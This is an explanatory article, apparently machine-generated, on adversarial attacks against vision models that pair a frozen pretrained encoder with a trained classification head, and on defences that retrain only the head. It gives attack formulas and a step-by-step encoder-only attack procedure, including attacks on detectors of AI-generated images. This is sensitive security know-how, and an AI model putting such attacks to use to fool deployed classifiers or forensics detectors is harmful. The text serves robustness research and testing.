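# Defending vision models against adversarial examples by retraining only the classification head

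## Frozen encoders, classification heads and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed very slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The usual defence is to retrain the whole model on altered images, which takes a lot of computation when the model is large. Many vision systems now combine a large pretrained network, which the user downloads and leaves unchanged, with a small classifier that the user trains for a specific task. Someone without the resources to retrain the large network can still retrain the classifier, and researchers have tried several ways to defend the system by doing only that. How well these defences appear to work depends greatly on whether the tester computed the altered images before or after adding the defence.

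### The two parts of the system

The *encoder* is a large network that turns an image x into a feature vector f(x), a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. The *head*, g, is a small classifier that turns the feature vector into one score per class, g(f(x)), and the system picks the class with the highest score. An encoder is *frozen* when training leaves its weights unchanged. The simplest head is a single linear layer, which computes one weighted sum of the features for each class. A linear head on a frozen encoder is called a *linear probe*.

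DINO, introduced by Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, is a typical way of making such an encoder and uses no labels. Two networks with the same architecture, a student and a teacher, receive different random crops of one image. Training adjusts the student until its output matches the teacher's, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The networks are mostly vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into square patches, convert each patch into a vector and pass the vectors through layers that mix information between them. An extra vector, the class token, gathers information about the whole image. The small model with 16-by-16-pixel patches, ViT-S/16, has 21 million weights and a class token of 384 numbers. Joining the class tokens of its last four layers into one vector of 1,536 features raised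 linear-probe accuracy from 76.1% to 77.0% on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Using six layers gave no further gain.

The obvious reason to train only the head is that it takes less computation. Even this small encoder took Caron and colleagues three days to train on two servers with eight GPUs each. A linear head that sorts 1,536 features into nine classes has 13,833 weights, about one for every 1,500 in the encoder. With ordinary training images, the user can save further computation by running each image through the frozen encoder once, storing the features and training the head on those.

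A frozen encoder can also serve many tasks at once. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DINOv3*, a report on a much larger descendant of DINO, that one pass through the encoder can feed several heads, which matters most on small devices. *Benchmarking DINOv3 for Multi-Task Stroke Analysis on Non-Contrast CT* (2025) describes this arrangement in medical imaging, with a frozen encoder and a light head for each task. The heads can be light because the features already contain most of the information a classifier needs. *DINOv2* (2023), which covers the generation between DINO and DINOv3, makes this point about single linear layers.

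Scarce data is another reason to freeze the encoder. *DWFF-Net* (2025), which identifies farmland habitats in remote-sensing images, freezes its DINOv3 encoder partly to save memory and partly because a specialised dataset is tiny compared with the pretraining data, so retraining everything would risk overfitting.

Freezing the encoder loses some accuracy. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) lists DINO at 78.2% on ImageNet with a linear probe and 83.6% after fine-tuning the whole network. Fine-tuning is sometimes practical, though. In *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of camera-trap models for British wildlife, adapting a DINOv3 encoder to the full dataset took about 91 minutes and 4.4 GB of GPU memory, since the encoder's developers had already done the pretraining. Adversarial training of the same network would take far more computation than this ordinary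 fine-tuning, because most of the work goes into computing the attacks.

### Adversarial examples and the budget ε

Take an image x with correct label y, and let pixel values run from 0 to 1. An adversarial example is x + δ, where the change δ satisfies

$$\arg\max_k\, g(f(x+\delta))_k \neq y, \qquad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n .$$

The first condition means that the system gives a wrong answer. The second lets any number of colour values change, but each by at most ε, the *perturbation budget*. The size of the largest change is called the L∞ norm of the perturbation. The third condition keeps the result a valid image.

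Authors write the budget ε in different units. A digital image usually stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software divides by 255 to get the 0-to-1 scale. A budget of 8/255 allows a change of 8 steps, or 0.0314, and a budget of 0.03 allows 7.65 steps, so the two are practically the same. *Torchattacks* (2020), which documents a software library of attacks, uses 8/255. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses ε = 8 for the small photographs of the CIFAR10 dataset.

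The conversion matters more when ε is tiny. An ε of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step, so saving the attacked picture as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds it back to the original. Such an attack works only if the attacker can feed unrounded numbers straight into the model. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, noticed that earlier work had largely ignored rounding, and they rounded their own attacked images before counting successes.

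*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why changes of only 3% per pixel can matter. The model's output is the weighted sum w·x, so changing the input by δ changes the output by w·δ. If an attacker shifts every pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the output, the output grows by εmn, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at ε = 0.03 the output grows by about 4,500m. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work, and their experiments supported this.

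In a system with a frozen encoder, the head receives only features. The budget limits how much the pixels change, but the definition sets no limit on how far f(x + δ) may lie from f(x).

### FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner

All three attacks follow the gradient of a loss, L(g(f(x)), y), which is large when the system is wrong. The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel makes the model's answer worse.

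The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step and spends the entire budget on it:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(g(f(x)), y)\big).$$

It is quick, and it would be the best possible attack if the loss were linear in the pixels.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a smaller step of size α and recomputes the gradient each time. Whenever a step carries a pixel outside the budget, the projection Π moves it back to the edge:

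$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(g(f(x^{t})), y)\big)\Big).$$

Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a random point within the budget. On CIFAR10 they trained with 7 steps of size 2 and ε = 8. They restarted PGD up to 100,000 times from different points and found that it nearly always ended at about the same loss. They concluded that other attacks relying on gradients alone would be unlikely to do much better. This evidence comes from small networks and small images and is not a proof, but PGD became the usual attack for testing defenses. Taking many steps can lower accuracy much further than taking one. In *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2025) attacked a large undefended network on ten ImageNet classes with ε = 0.1. Accuracy fell from 100% to 89.4% under FGSM and to 8.4% under PGD.

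The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. Instead of doing as much damage as possible within a fixed budget, it looks for the smallest change that succeeds, by minimising

$$\|\delta\| + c \cdot s(x+\delta),$$

where s drops to zero or below once the model gives the wrong class that the attacker wants. The constant c sets the balance. If it is too small, the image barely changes and the attack fails; if it is too large, the attack succeeds with a bigger change than it needed. Carlini and Wagner search for a good value of c separately for each image. The best-known version measures δ by ordinary Euclidean distance and has no ε at all, so a robust accuracy under this attack does not correspond to any particular per-pixel budget.

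Freezing the encoder stops the defender from changing the weights of f, but the attacker can still compute gradients through them.

### Adversarial training with most of the weights fixed

Adversarial training means training on attacked images and recomputing them against the current model at every step. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM. Mądry and colleagues put the idea in its general form, as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. With θ for the encoder's weights and φ for the head's, it reads

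$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\phi(f_\theta(x+\delta)),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and in practice PGD gives an approximate answer to it. The outer minimisation is the defender's: find weights for which even the worst permitted change does little harm, on average over the data. When the encoder is frozen at its pretrained weights θ₀, the problem becomes

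$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\phi(f_{\theta_0}(x+\delta)),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The defender now minimizes over φ alone, which leaves a few thousand adjustable weights instead of millions. The attacker keeps the same budget and can still attack through the encoder. The frozen encoder puts a hard limit on how robust any head can be. If permitted changes can give a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat the same feature vector, every head, however large, will give both the same label and misclassify one of them.

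How often that happens with real encoders is an empirical question. Mądry and colleagues had already found that robustness requires a larger network than plain accuracy does. When trained against PGD, their smallest networks predicted one class for every image, although the same networks learned well from clean images. However, they enlarged whole networks, so their result does not show whether a larger head can compensate for a fixed encoder.

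### What the attacker has access to

In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has the model's weights and uses them to compute the attack. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker computes the attack on a different model, and it often works on the target model too. Terminology varies. For example, Gupta and Passerone call attacks that use a substitute model "gray-box" in one place and "black-box" in another.

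A *static attack* is a set of attacked images that the tester computes once, before adding a defence, and then reuses to measure the defended system. This is convenient, and software makes it easier. *Torchattacks*, for example, describes a function that saves a whole test set of attacked images to disk. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows the defence and computes the attack against the entire defended system, including any component meant to detect attacks.

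Measured robustness can depend heavily on which network is used to compute the attack. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR10 that classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. It scored 86.0% on seven-step PGD images computed on a copy that had received only normal training, but 50.0% on those computed on the network itself. Using twenty steps with the same perturbation budget as the other attacks lowered its accuracy to 45.8%.

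White-box results can also overstate a defence's robustness. *Gradient masking* occurs when a model's gradients mislead the attack, so the model looks robust even though adversarial examples still exist within the budget. One sign is that the model does better against white-box attacks than against transfer attacks, since an attacker with more information should not do worse. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, reports this pattern for networks trained on FGSM images. A defence can also withstand existing attacks but fail against later ones. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier copy, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's new attacks then succeeded against it every time.

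### The ETH Zurich study

Rando, Naimi and colleagues at ETH Zurich asked in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (2022) whether three known defences still help when the encoder stays frozen and only the head is trained.

They used DINO's ViT-S/16 as the encoder, with the 1,536 features from the last four class tokens. Training on all of ImageNet would have taken too much compute, so they grouped some of its classes into nine super-classes: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. After balancing, the dataset had 93,600 training images and 3,600 validation images (400 per super-class). Each experiment ran on a single GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. Without any defence, a linear head reached 97.3% clean accuracy.

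The clean accuracy of 97.3% is so high partly because the task is easy. Mistaking one breed of dog for another doesn't count as an error, and an attacker has to make the model predict a different kind of animal. With 3,600 validation images, the sampling error is about half a percentage point either way, so very small differences in clean accuracy mean little.

The first defence is adversarial training of the head, with PGD attacks recomputed against the latest version of the head during training. The second, ensemble adversarial training, mixes clean images with attacked images computed on a separate, fixed model for the same task. The third, which Rando and colleagues call an ensemble of specialized networks, uses a detector trained to identify tampered images from their features. Suspect images go to a head trained on attacked images, and all others go to the ordinary head.

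## Choosing the attacker and measuring the undefended system

The tester has to decide what the attacker knows before testing any of these defences. In the ETH Zurich study, the same undefended DINO classifier scored 65.2% or 0.0% on images altered within the same budget, depending on which network Rando and colleagues used to compute the changes.

### What the attacker knows

The weakest attacker can only send images to the system and read its answers. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of queries needed to find an adversarial example this way, by trial and error, at roughly 1,000 to 100,000. An attacker who has a similar public model can avoid most of those queries by computing a transfer attack on it. Other attackers have the system's encoder but not its head. The strongest attacker has both and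 can run an ordinary white-box attack.

If the user downloaded the encoder, it is natural to assume that the attacker has it too. The user trains the head privately, often on private data, but anyone can download the same encoder. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) write in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* that practitioners rarely pretrain their own encoder, and Arakelyan and colleagues explain that pretraining needs too much data and computation. An attacker who doesn't know which encoder a system uses can still try the popular ones in turn.

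Arakelyan and colleagues call an attacker with this partial knowledge "grey-box". To measure how much the encoder alone helps an attacker, they trained 352 classifiers from 21 families of public encoders, varying the dataset and fine-tuning method. They then transferred attacks between about 20,000 pairs of classifiers that shared an encoder. Having the encoder's weights helped about as much as knowing everything else about how the classifier was built. Attacks computed on the encoder alone were more effective than a strong query-based attack and often nearly as effective as white-box attacks.

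Full access is still worth testing, since a well-run white-box attack should give the lowest accuracy of all.

### White-box results on ImageNet

Rando and colleagues first attacked four undefended classifiers on the full 1,000-class ImageNet task, with full access to each. Two used DINO encoders: the small ViT-S/16 and the larger ViT-B/16, which has 85 million weights. The third had the same ViT-B/16 architecture but was trained with supervision on labelled images. The fourth was ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, which builds its features by sliding small filters across the image.

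| Accuracy | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.001 | PGD, ε = 0.03 | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 76.8% | 49.6% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 77.9% | 56.8% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 80.2% | 47.7% | 0.7% | 17.3% | 14.5% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.7% | 43.9% | 0.1% | 8.0% | 24.3% | 7.2% |

At ε = 0.03, PGD pushes accuracy too close to zero for a useful comparison between models. The small DINO classifier drops from 76.8% to 0.0%, and the supervised transformer drops to 0.7%. Even at ε = 0.001, a change so small that 8-bit rounding would erase it, the small DINO classifier loses more than a third of its accuracy.

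Rando and colleagues concluded that DINO's training without labels makes no significant difference to robustness. Under PGD at ε = 0.001, the larger DINO model loses 21 points of accuracy, while the supervised model with the same architecture loses 32. The order reverses under FGSM at ε = 0.03, where DINO has 1.8% accuracy and the supervised model has 17.3%. I would read little into either gap, since both disappear under PGD at ε = 0.03.

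The FGSM results for ResNet-50 show why a one-step attack makes a bad baseline. Accuracy rises from 8.0% to 24.3% as the budget grows from 0.03 to 0.1. True robustness can't rise with the budget, because every change allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.1. The single long step probably overshoots, and PGD at 0.1 brings the same network down to 0.0%. The 7.2% accuracy under Carlini-Wagner also needs caution, because Rando and colleagues fixed the constant c at 50 instead of searching for a good value for each image.

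They also report two different sample sizes, a random 3,000 images from the ImageNet validation set in the text and all 50,000 in the captions. An accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about 1.8 points either way with 3,000 images, and by less than half a point with 50,000. The collapse at 0.03 is far too large for this to matter, but small differences between models at 0.001 would be harder to trust.

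The nine-class task used to test the defences is easier to protect, but only against tiny changes. At ε = 0.001, PGD lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 89.2%, a much smaller loss than on the full task, presumably because the nine classes are broad. At ε = 0.03, accuracy again fell to 0.0%.

### Attacks computed on a different model

To imitate an attacker who has only a similar model, Rando and colleagues computed PGD images at ε = 0.03 on each of the four networks and tested each set on all four. Each row below is the network that classified the images, and each column is the network used to compute them.

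| Accuracy of | Attack from DINO ViT-S/16 | Attack from DINO ViT-B/16 | Attack from supervised ViT-B/16 | Attack from ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 0.0% | 5.2% | 47.1% | 65.2% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 12.5% | 0.0% | 47.8% | 68.4% |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 41.1% | 31.4% | 0.8% | 74.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.3% | 48.5% | 59.7% | 0.1% |

(The supervised model scores 0.8% on its own attack here and 0.7% in the earlier table. Two different samples would explain that, but so would a second run of PGD from new random starting points.)

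Adversarial images computed on the larger DINO model fool the small one almost as well as images computed on the small model itself, reducing its accuracy to 5.2%. Images computed on ResNet-50 leave it at 65.2%, about 12 points below its clean accuracy. The baseline in a transfer test therefore depends heavily on the substitute model, and a meaningful test should use one from the same family as the target. DINO's training also made attacks transfer somewhat more easily between transformers and the convolutional network, in both directions. For example, ResNet-50 scores 59.7% on attacks from the supervised transformer but 48.5% on attacks from the DINO model of the same size.

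### Attacking the encoder without using the head

An attacker who has the encoder but not the head can't compute the classification loss. In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) instead trained a generator to produce one perturbation that shifts the features of almost any image. They assumed that the attacker had bought or downloaded the encoder and knew neither its pretraining data nor the user's task. They attacked small ResNet-18 encoders, pretrained on ImageNet by 14 methods, with a perturbation budget of 10/255. The success rate, averaged over several test settings, ranged from 67% to 83% depending on the pretraining method.

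Pulfer and colleagues compute a separate perturbation for each image, which is simpler and does more damage. Their *task-agnostic attack* looks for the allowed change that turns the image's features as far as possible from their original direction:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \cos\big(f(x+\delta)-\mu,\; f(x)-\mu\big), \qquad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

The cosine is 1 when two feature vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The head g does not appear anywhere. The procedure is PGD with a different loss:

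1. Run a set of ordinary images through the encoder and average their features to get μ.
2. Run the image to be attacked through the encoder, subtract μ and store the result.
3. Run the current version of the image through the encoder, subtract μ and compute the cosine with the stored vector.
4. Take one PGD step in the direction that lowers the cosine.
5. Repeat the last two steps 50 times, then round the result to an ordinary 8-bit image, save it and load it again for testing.

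Subtracting μ matters because some encoders produce features that all lie on the same side of the origin, so the angle between any two is small even for very different images. In practice, this centring made the attack only modestly stronger. It lowered accuracy under attack from 9.2% to 6.2% for MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and from 0.4% to 0.2% for DINOv2.

Pulfer and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 8/255 but also fixed the overall distortion at a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels. This is a root-mean-square change of about 2.55/255, so these attacks are weaker than the 8/255 limit suggests.

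The attacker can disturb the class token, the patch tokens (the output vectors for the squares of the image) or both. The table gives results for DINOv2 ViT-S on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. Segmentation means labelling every pixel, and its score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, with 100 as a perfect match.

| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
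|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4 |
| Encoder only, class token | 7.9% | 19.2 |
| Encoder only, patch tokens | 0.1% | 11.6 |
| Encoder only, both | 2.0% | 13.3 |
| Using the classification head | 0.0% | 19.8 |
| Using the segmentation head | 40.6% | 9.2 |

Knowing the classification head barely helps the attacker, lowering accuracy only from 0.1% to 0.0%. The attack on the segmentation head works well against segmentation but leaves classification accuracy at 40.6%, whereas the attack on the patch tokens ruins both. Attacking the class token at the sixth of the twelve layers leaves accuracy at 91.1%, compared with 7.5% at the last layer.

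The attack harms image retrieval, which finds pictures of the same building by comparing features, just as badly. On the easy queries of the Oxford buildings dataset, it lowered mean average precision, a score for how high the correct pictures rank, from 82.1 to 0.6. The score of DINOv2's largest model, which has 1.1 billion weights, fell from 85.2 to 7.4, so scale helped only slightly.

The attacker did not need the classification head to make these images, so retraining only the head does not change their effect on the features. A new head can help only by recovering the right class from features that the attack has already changed.

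### When the attacker's copy of the encoder is out of date

Many users adjust the encoder a little, so Pulfer and colleagues also tested attacks computed on the public version against fine-tuned copies. They fine-tuned some copies with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to the attention layers, and others by updating every weight. They measured accuracy on ImageNette, ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart. Under the task-agnostic attack, DINOv2's accuracy was 0.2% without fine-tuning, 10.4% with LoRA and 92.4% with full fine-tuning. MAE's was 6.2%, 15.6% and 87.3%.

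The 92.4% shows only that the weights have moved away from the attacker's copy, not that the model is defended. Someone who obtained the tuned weights could compute a new attack on them. Full fine-tuning may not reliably stop even the old attack. Zhou and colleagues fully fine-tuned an encoder on each of four datasets, and their single perturbation still worked well. Their encoder was much smaller and their budget larger, which may explain the different result.

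Attacks also transferred poorly between different public encoders. Pulfer and colleagues tried 18 and found that transfer was more likely between two sizes of the same model, though still inconsistent. The choice of attack partly explains this. With a more visible distortion of about 6.4 steps out of 255, PGD images computed on iBOT, a relative of DINO, left DINOv2 with 85.5% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 39.2% when they switched to the structure invariant attack (SIA), which averages gradients over many randomly flipped, resized and shifted copies of the image. A system that withstands transferred PGD may therefore still be vulnerable to a better transfer attack.

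### Detectors of synthetic images

People have a reason to attack image forensics systems. Many recent detectors of AI-generated pictures consist of a frozen encoder and a shallow head that classifies images as real or fake. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) attacked such detectors without using the original heads. They trained a substitute head on real and generated images and ran PGD against it.

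They first tried the attack with a substitute head trained on the same images as the detector, with the same data augmentation (random alterations made to images during training). On detectors built on CLIP and Swin, two other widely used encoders, it worked on nearly every image the detector had classified correctly, about as often as a white-box attack. Against the CLIP detector, success fell to 85% when the substitute head learned from different images, and to 70% when the attacker did not know the augmentation either. Pushing the features away from their original direction, as Arakelyan and colleagues had done, worked only about half the time. One likely reason is that a large move in feature space can change what the picture seems to show without changing whether it looks generated. A baseline for a narrow task like this should therefore include an attack through a substitute head.

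The detector built on DINOv2 resisted attack better than the others. The attack through a substitute head fooled it on a little over half the images, even with matching training data, and white-box PGD fooled it on only 62%. Musso and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's training gives it smoother, more stable features, but they did not test this explanation. I doubt the encoder is that robust, because their attacks ran for only 14 steps at 8/255. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) used 50 steps at a budget of 3/255 and lowered a DINOv2 classifier's accuracy from 94.9% to 0.0%. The comparison isn't exact because the tasks and heads differ, but a longer attack would be the obvious check.

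### What to record before adding a defence

A classifier's accuracy on images with ordinary damage does not predict its accuracy under attack. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) measured both on the same DINOv2 classifier. Accuracy was 94.9% on clean images, about 94.5% after blurring or JPEG compression, and zero under PGD.

Small processing steps can also make an undefended system look robust. In the dithering study, Belousov and colleagues flipped finished PGD images left to right before classifying them, and accuracy rose from 0.0% to 31.5%. Using JPEG compression instead raised it to 52.7%. Neither step is much of a defence, since accuracy on SIA images was only 1.2% with flipping and 2.8% with compression. But a tester who resizes or compresses the stored images without noticing could credit a new head with a gain that came from the processing.

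A usable baseline therefore needs a record of:

- what the attacker has, including the exact version of the encoder and the layers and tokens that the head reads
- the number of test images, how the tester chose them, and clean accuracy on those same images
- accuracy after ordinary distortions, separate from accuracy under attack
- the attack's budget, number of steps, step size and restarts, and whether the attacked images went through 8-bit rounding
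- accuracy at several budgets, including one large enough to bring the undefended system close to zero
- separate results for attacks that use the head, attacks on the encoder alone and attacks from another encoder
- every processing step between computing an attacked image and classifying it
- the attack code as well as the images, so that the tester can later run the attack against the defended system

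## Adversarial training of the head on an ordinary encoder

Adversarial training is one of the most effective defences when the defender can change the whole network, so the obvious approach with a frozen encoder is to adversarially train only the head. On a standard encoder, one pretrained without adversarial training, this works against tiny changes to the image but fails against the larger changes that researchers normally test.

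### The procedure

For each batch of training images, the defender does the following:

1. Run PGD on each image, following the gradient back through the current head and the frozen encoder to the pixels.
2. Run the attacked images through the encoder again and adjust the head's weights to lower the loss, leaving the encoder's weights alone.
3. Go on to the next batch and attack the updated head.

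The defender has to rerun the attack after each update to the head, because the new weights change which perturbations fool the model. The defender therefore can't run each image through the encoder once and store the features, as in training on clean images. With seven PGD steps, every image goes forward and backward through the encoder seven times before each update to the head, so freezing the encoder saves much less computation than it does in ordinary training.

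### The ETH Zurich trial

Rando and colleagues first adversarially trained a linear head on DINO's ViT-S/16 and found that it did not generalise properly. They replaced it with a network with three hidden layers of 2,048, 1,024 and 512 units, which they trained for five epochs (passes through the training set). The new head has about 5.8 million weights, over 400 times as many as the linear head and more than a quarter as many as the encoder.

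The larger head worked when ε was small, but its accuracy collapsed as ε grew. Rando and colleagues show the accuracies only in a plot with a logarithmic ε axis, so the exact value at which the collapse begins is harder to read than the trend.

The success at small ε is also less impressive because the attack did little damage there. At ε = 0.001, the undefended classifier still got 89.2% of the attacked images right, compared with 97.3% of the clean ones, so even a perfect defence could recover only about eight percentage points.

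A perturbation of ε = 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level, so 8-bit rounding erases it if the attacker has to submit an image file. A head that withstands perturbations of this size therefore protects against attackers who can feed unrounded numbers directly into the model, which is a much rarer kind of access.

The one exception is a system that shrinks large pictures by averaging each block of four pixels, because raising one pixel by a single level then raises the average by a quarter of a level. But an attacker who can do this can make larger changes just as easily. The usual test budget of 8/255 is about 31 times 0.001.

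To explain the collapse, Rando and colleagues plotted the features of clean and attacked training images at ε = 0.03. The attack had moved images into a region where the head could no longer separate the classes, and they thought the frozen encoder was the most likely reason. The plot is weak evidence for this, because it reduces 1,536 features to two dimensions, and classes that overlap in two dimensions may still be separable in all 1,536.

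### When no head can succeed

A more exact explanation starts from all the feature vectors that an attacker can produce from one image. Call this set S(x):

$$S(x) = \{\, f(x+\delta) : \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon,\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^n \,\}.$$

If S(x) for a dog picture and S(x′) for a cat picture share a vector, the attacker can give both pictures the same features, and any head, whatever its size and training, will misclassify at least one of them. Raising ε adds vectors to every S(x) and removes none, so overlaps can only become more common. This fits the collapse that Rando and colleagues saw.

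In *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023) showed how to calculate the best accuracy under attack that any head could achieve on a given encoder. They link two images of different classes if an attacker can alter both so that the encoder gives the same output for each. For each linked pair, the head's probability of classifying one image correctly under attack plus its probability for the other can't exceed one. If ten dog pictures can be linked to ten different cat pictures, any head will fail on at least ten of the twenty under attack.

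One of their examples shows how an encoder can make an attack easier. The "image" consists of two numbers, and the encoder replaces negative numbers with zero. Take the points (1, 4) and (9, −5) from different classes, and measure changes by Euclidean distance. Without the encoder, the attacker would have to move both points to their midpoint, a change of about 6.02 each. With the encoder, a change of 5 each is enough. The first point moves to (4, 0) and the second to (4, −5), and the encoder outputs (4, 0) for both, so the head cannot recover the difference between them.

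Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). Layers that set negative values to zero, and layers with few outputs, raised the lowest loss any head could achieve. Adversarial training of the encoder reduced it.

The method can't handle the attention layers in vision transformers, so it doesn't give a limit for DINO. Using an ordinary attack to search for overlaps would be a poor substitute, because Bhagoji and colleagues found a modified version of PGD far less effective at this than their own algorithm. The undefended DINO classifier's 0.0% accuracy shows only that one head fails, not that the sets overlap. Overlap is a plausible cause of the collapse at ε = 0.03, but the ETH Zurich experiments do not establish it.

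### The margin condition for a linear head

For a linear head, there is a simple condition that guarantees a correct answer. The head gives class k the score w_k · f(x) + b_k, where w_k is a list of weights and b_k is a constant. Let R(x) be the largest distance that the attacker can move the features:

$$R(x) = \max_{\delta}\, \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 .$$

Suppose that the correct class y is ahead of another class j on the clean image. The attack changes the gap between their scores by (w_y − w_j) · (f(x+δ) − f(x)). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is never larger than the length of the first vector times the length of the second. The head therefore stays correct if, for every other class j,

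$$(w_y - w_j)\cdot f(x) + b_y - b_j \;>\; \|w_y - w_j\|_2 \, R(x).$$

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves this for heads without the constants b. Dividing both sides by ‖w_y − w_j‖ shows that the features must be farther from the boundary between the two classes than the attacker can move them.

A head therefore can't become more robust just by making its scores larger. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, point out that multiplying all the weights by a constant widens every gap between class scores and lowers the usual training loss without moving any decision boundary.

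Here is an example with two features. Let w_dog − w_cat = (3, 4), which has length 5, and leave out the constants. A dog picture has features (2, 1), so the dog score is ahead by 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, and the picture lies 10/5 = 2 from the boundary. A cat picture at (−0.4, −2.2) has a gap of −10 and lies 2 from the boundary on the other side. The result depends on how the attacker can move these features:

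| Possible movement of the features | This head | Best possible head |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 in any direction | Right on both | Right on both |
| Up to 3 in any direction | Wrong on both | Wrong on at least one |
| Up to 4, in the first feature only | Wrong on both | Right on both |

In the first row, 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 is less than 10, so the condition guarantees a correct answer. In the second, the attacker can move both pictures to the midpoint (0.8, −0.6), where no head can tell them apart.

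A new head helps in the third row. Lowering the dog's first feature by 4 gives (−2, 1) and a gap of −2, so the old head classifies it as a cat. But the second feature is still 1 for the dog and −2.2 for the cat. A head that uses only the second feature, with the boundary at −0.6, classifies both correctly whatever the attacker does to the first. This head doesn't satisfy the margin condition, since the dog is only 1.6 from the new boundary and the attacker can move it by 4. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it assumes the attacker can move the features in the worst possible direction.

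Adversarial training of the head thus, in effect, searches for features that the attacker can't change much, and it can find them only if the encoder provides them. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) concludes that the feature-learning step determines whether a classifier is robust, and illustrates how a single unnecessary feature can leave it open to attack. A head could ignore such a feature if the encoder kept it separate from the useful ones, but ordinary pretraining doesn't require the encoder to do so.

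The search also becomes harder if the weak directions differ from one image to the next. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) considers an attacker who can move features any distance, but only within a random low-dimensional subspace. This attacker defeats any classifier that must answer every time, but one that may decline to answer on unusual inputs can do better if the classes are well separated in feature space.

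### How tight the condition is in practice

Nern and colleagues tested the margin condition on encoders that had already had adversarial training. On one pretrained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), a linear head for CIFAR-10 classified 42.2% of images correctly under PGD at 8/255, but only 13.4% of images met the condition (11.3% according to an appendix). All the images that met it were classified correctly under attack, as the theorem requires. Most of the correctly classified images did not meet it, so a user who relied on the condition would greatly underestimate how many images were safe.

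They also compared how far an attack could move the features of small networks that read the orientation of simple shapes. At a budget of 16/255, the largest movement averaged 23.80 after ordinary training and 2.29 after adversarial training. It averaged 29.25 in a network with random weights, so ordinary training had reduced the movement by only about a fifth. These numbers don't directly measure robustness, because a network that produces larger features overall may also have larger distances between its classes.

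A second theorem from the same paper limits how much an attack can raise the loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the average increase on a given set of images is at most

$$2\,\max_k \|w_k\|_2 \times \text{the average of } R(x).$$

Shrinking the head's weights lowers the limit on the increase in loss under attack, but it doesn't necessarily make the head harder to fool. Halving all the weights and constants of a linear head, for example, halves the limit but leaves every answer unchanged. When Nern and colleagues penalised large weights, the increase in loss on CIFAR10 fell from 0.74 to 0.46. They did not report robust accuracy for this test, so it is weak evidence that the penalty made the head harder to fool.

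### Adversarial training at 8/255

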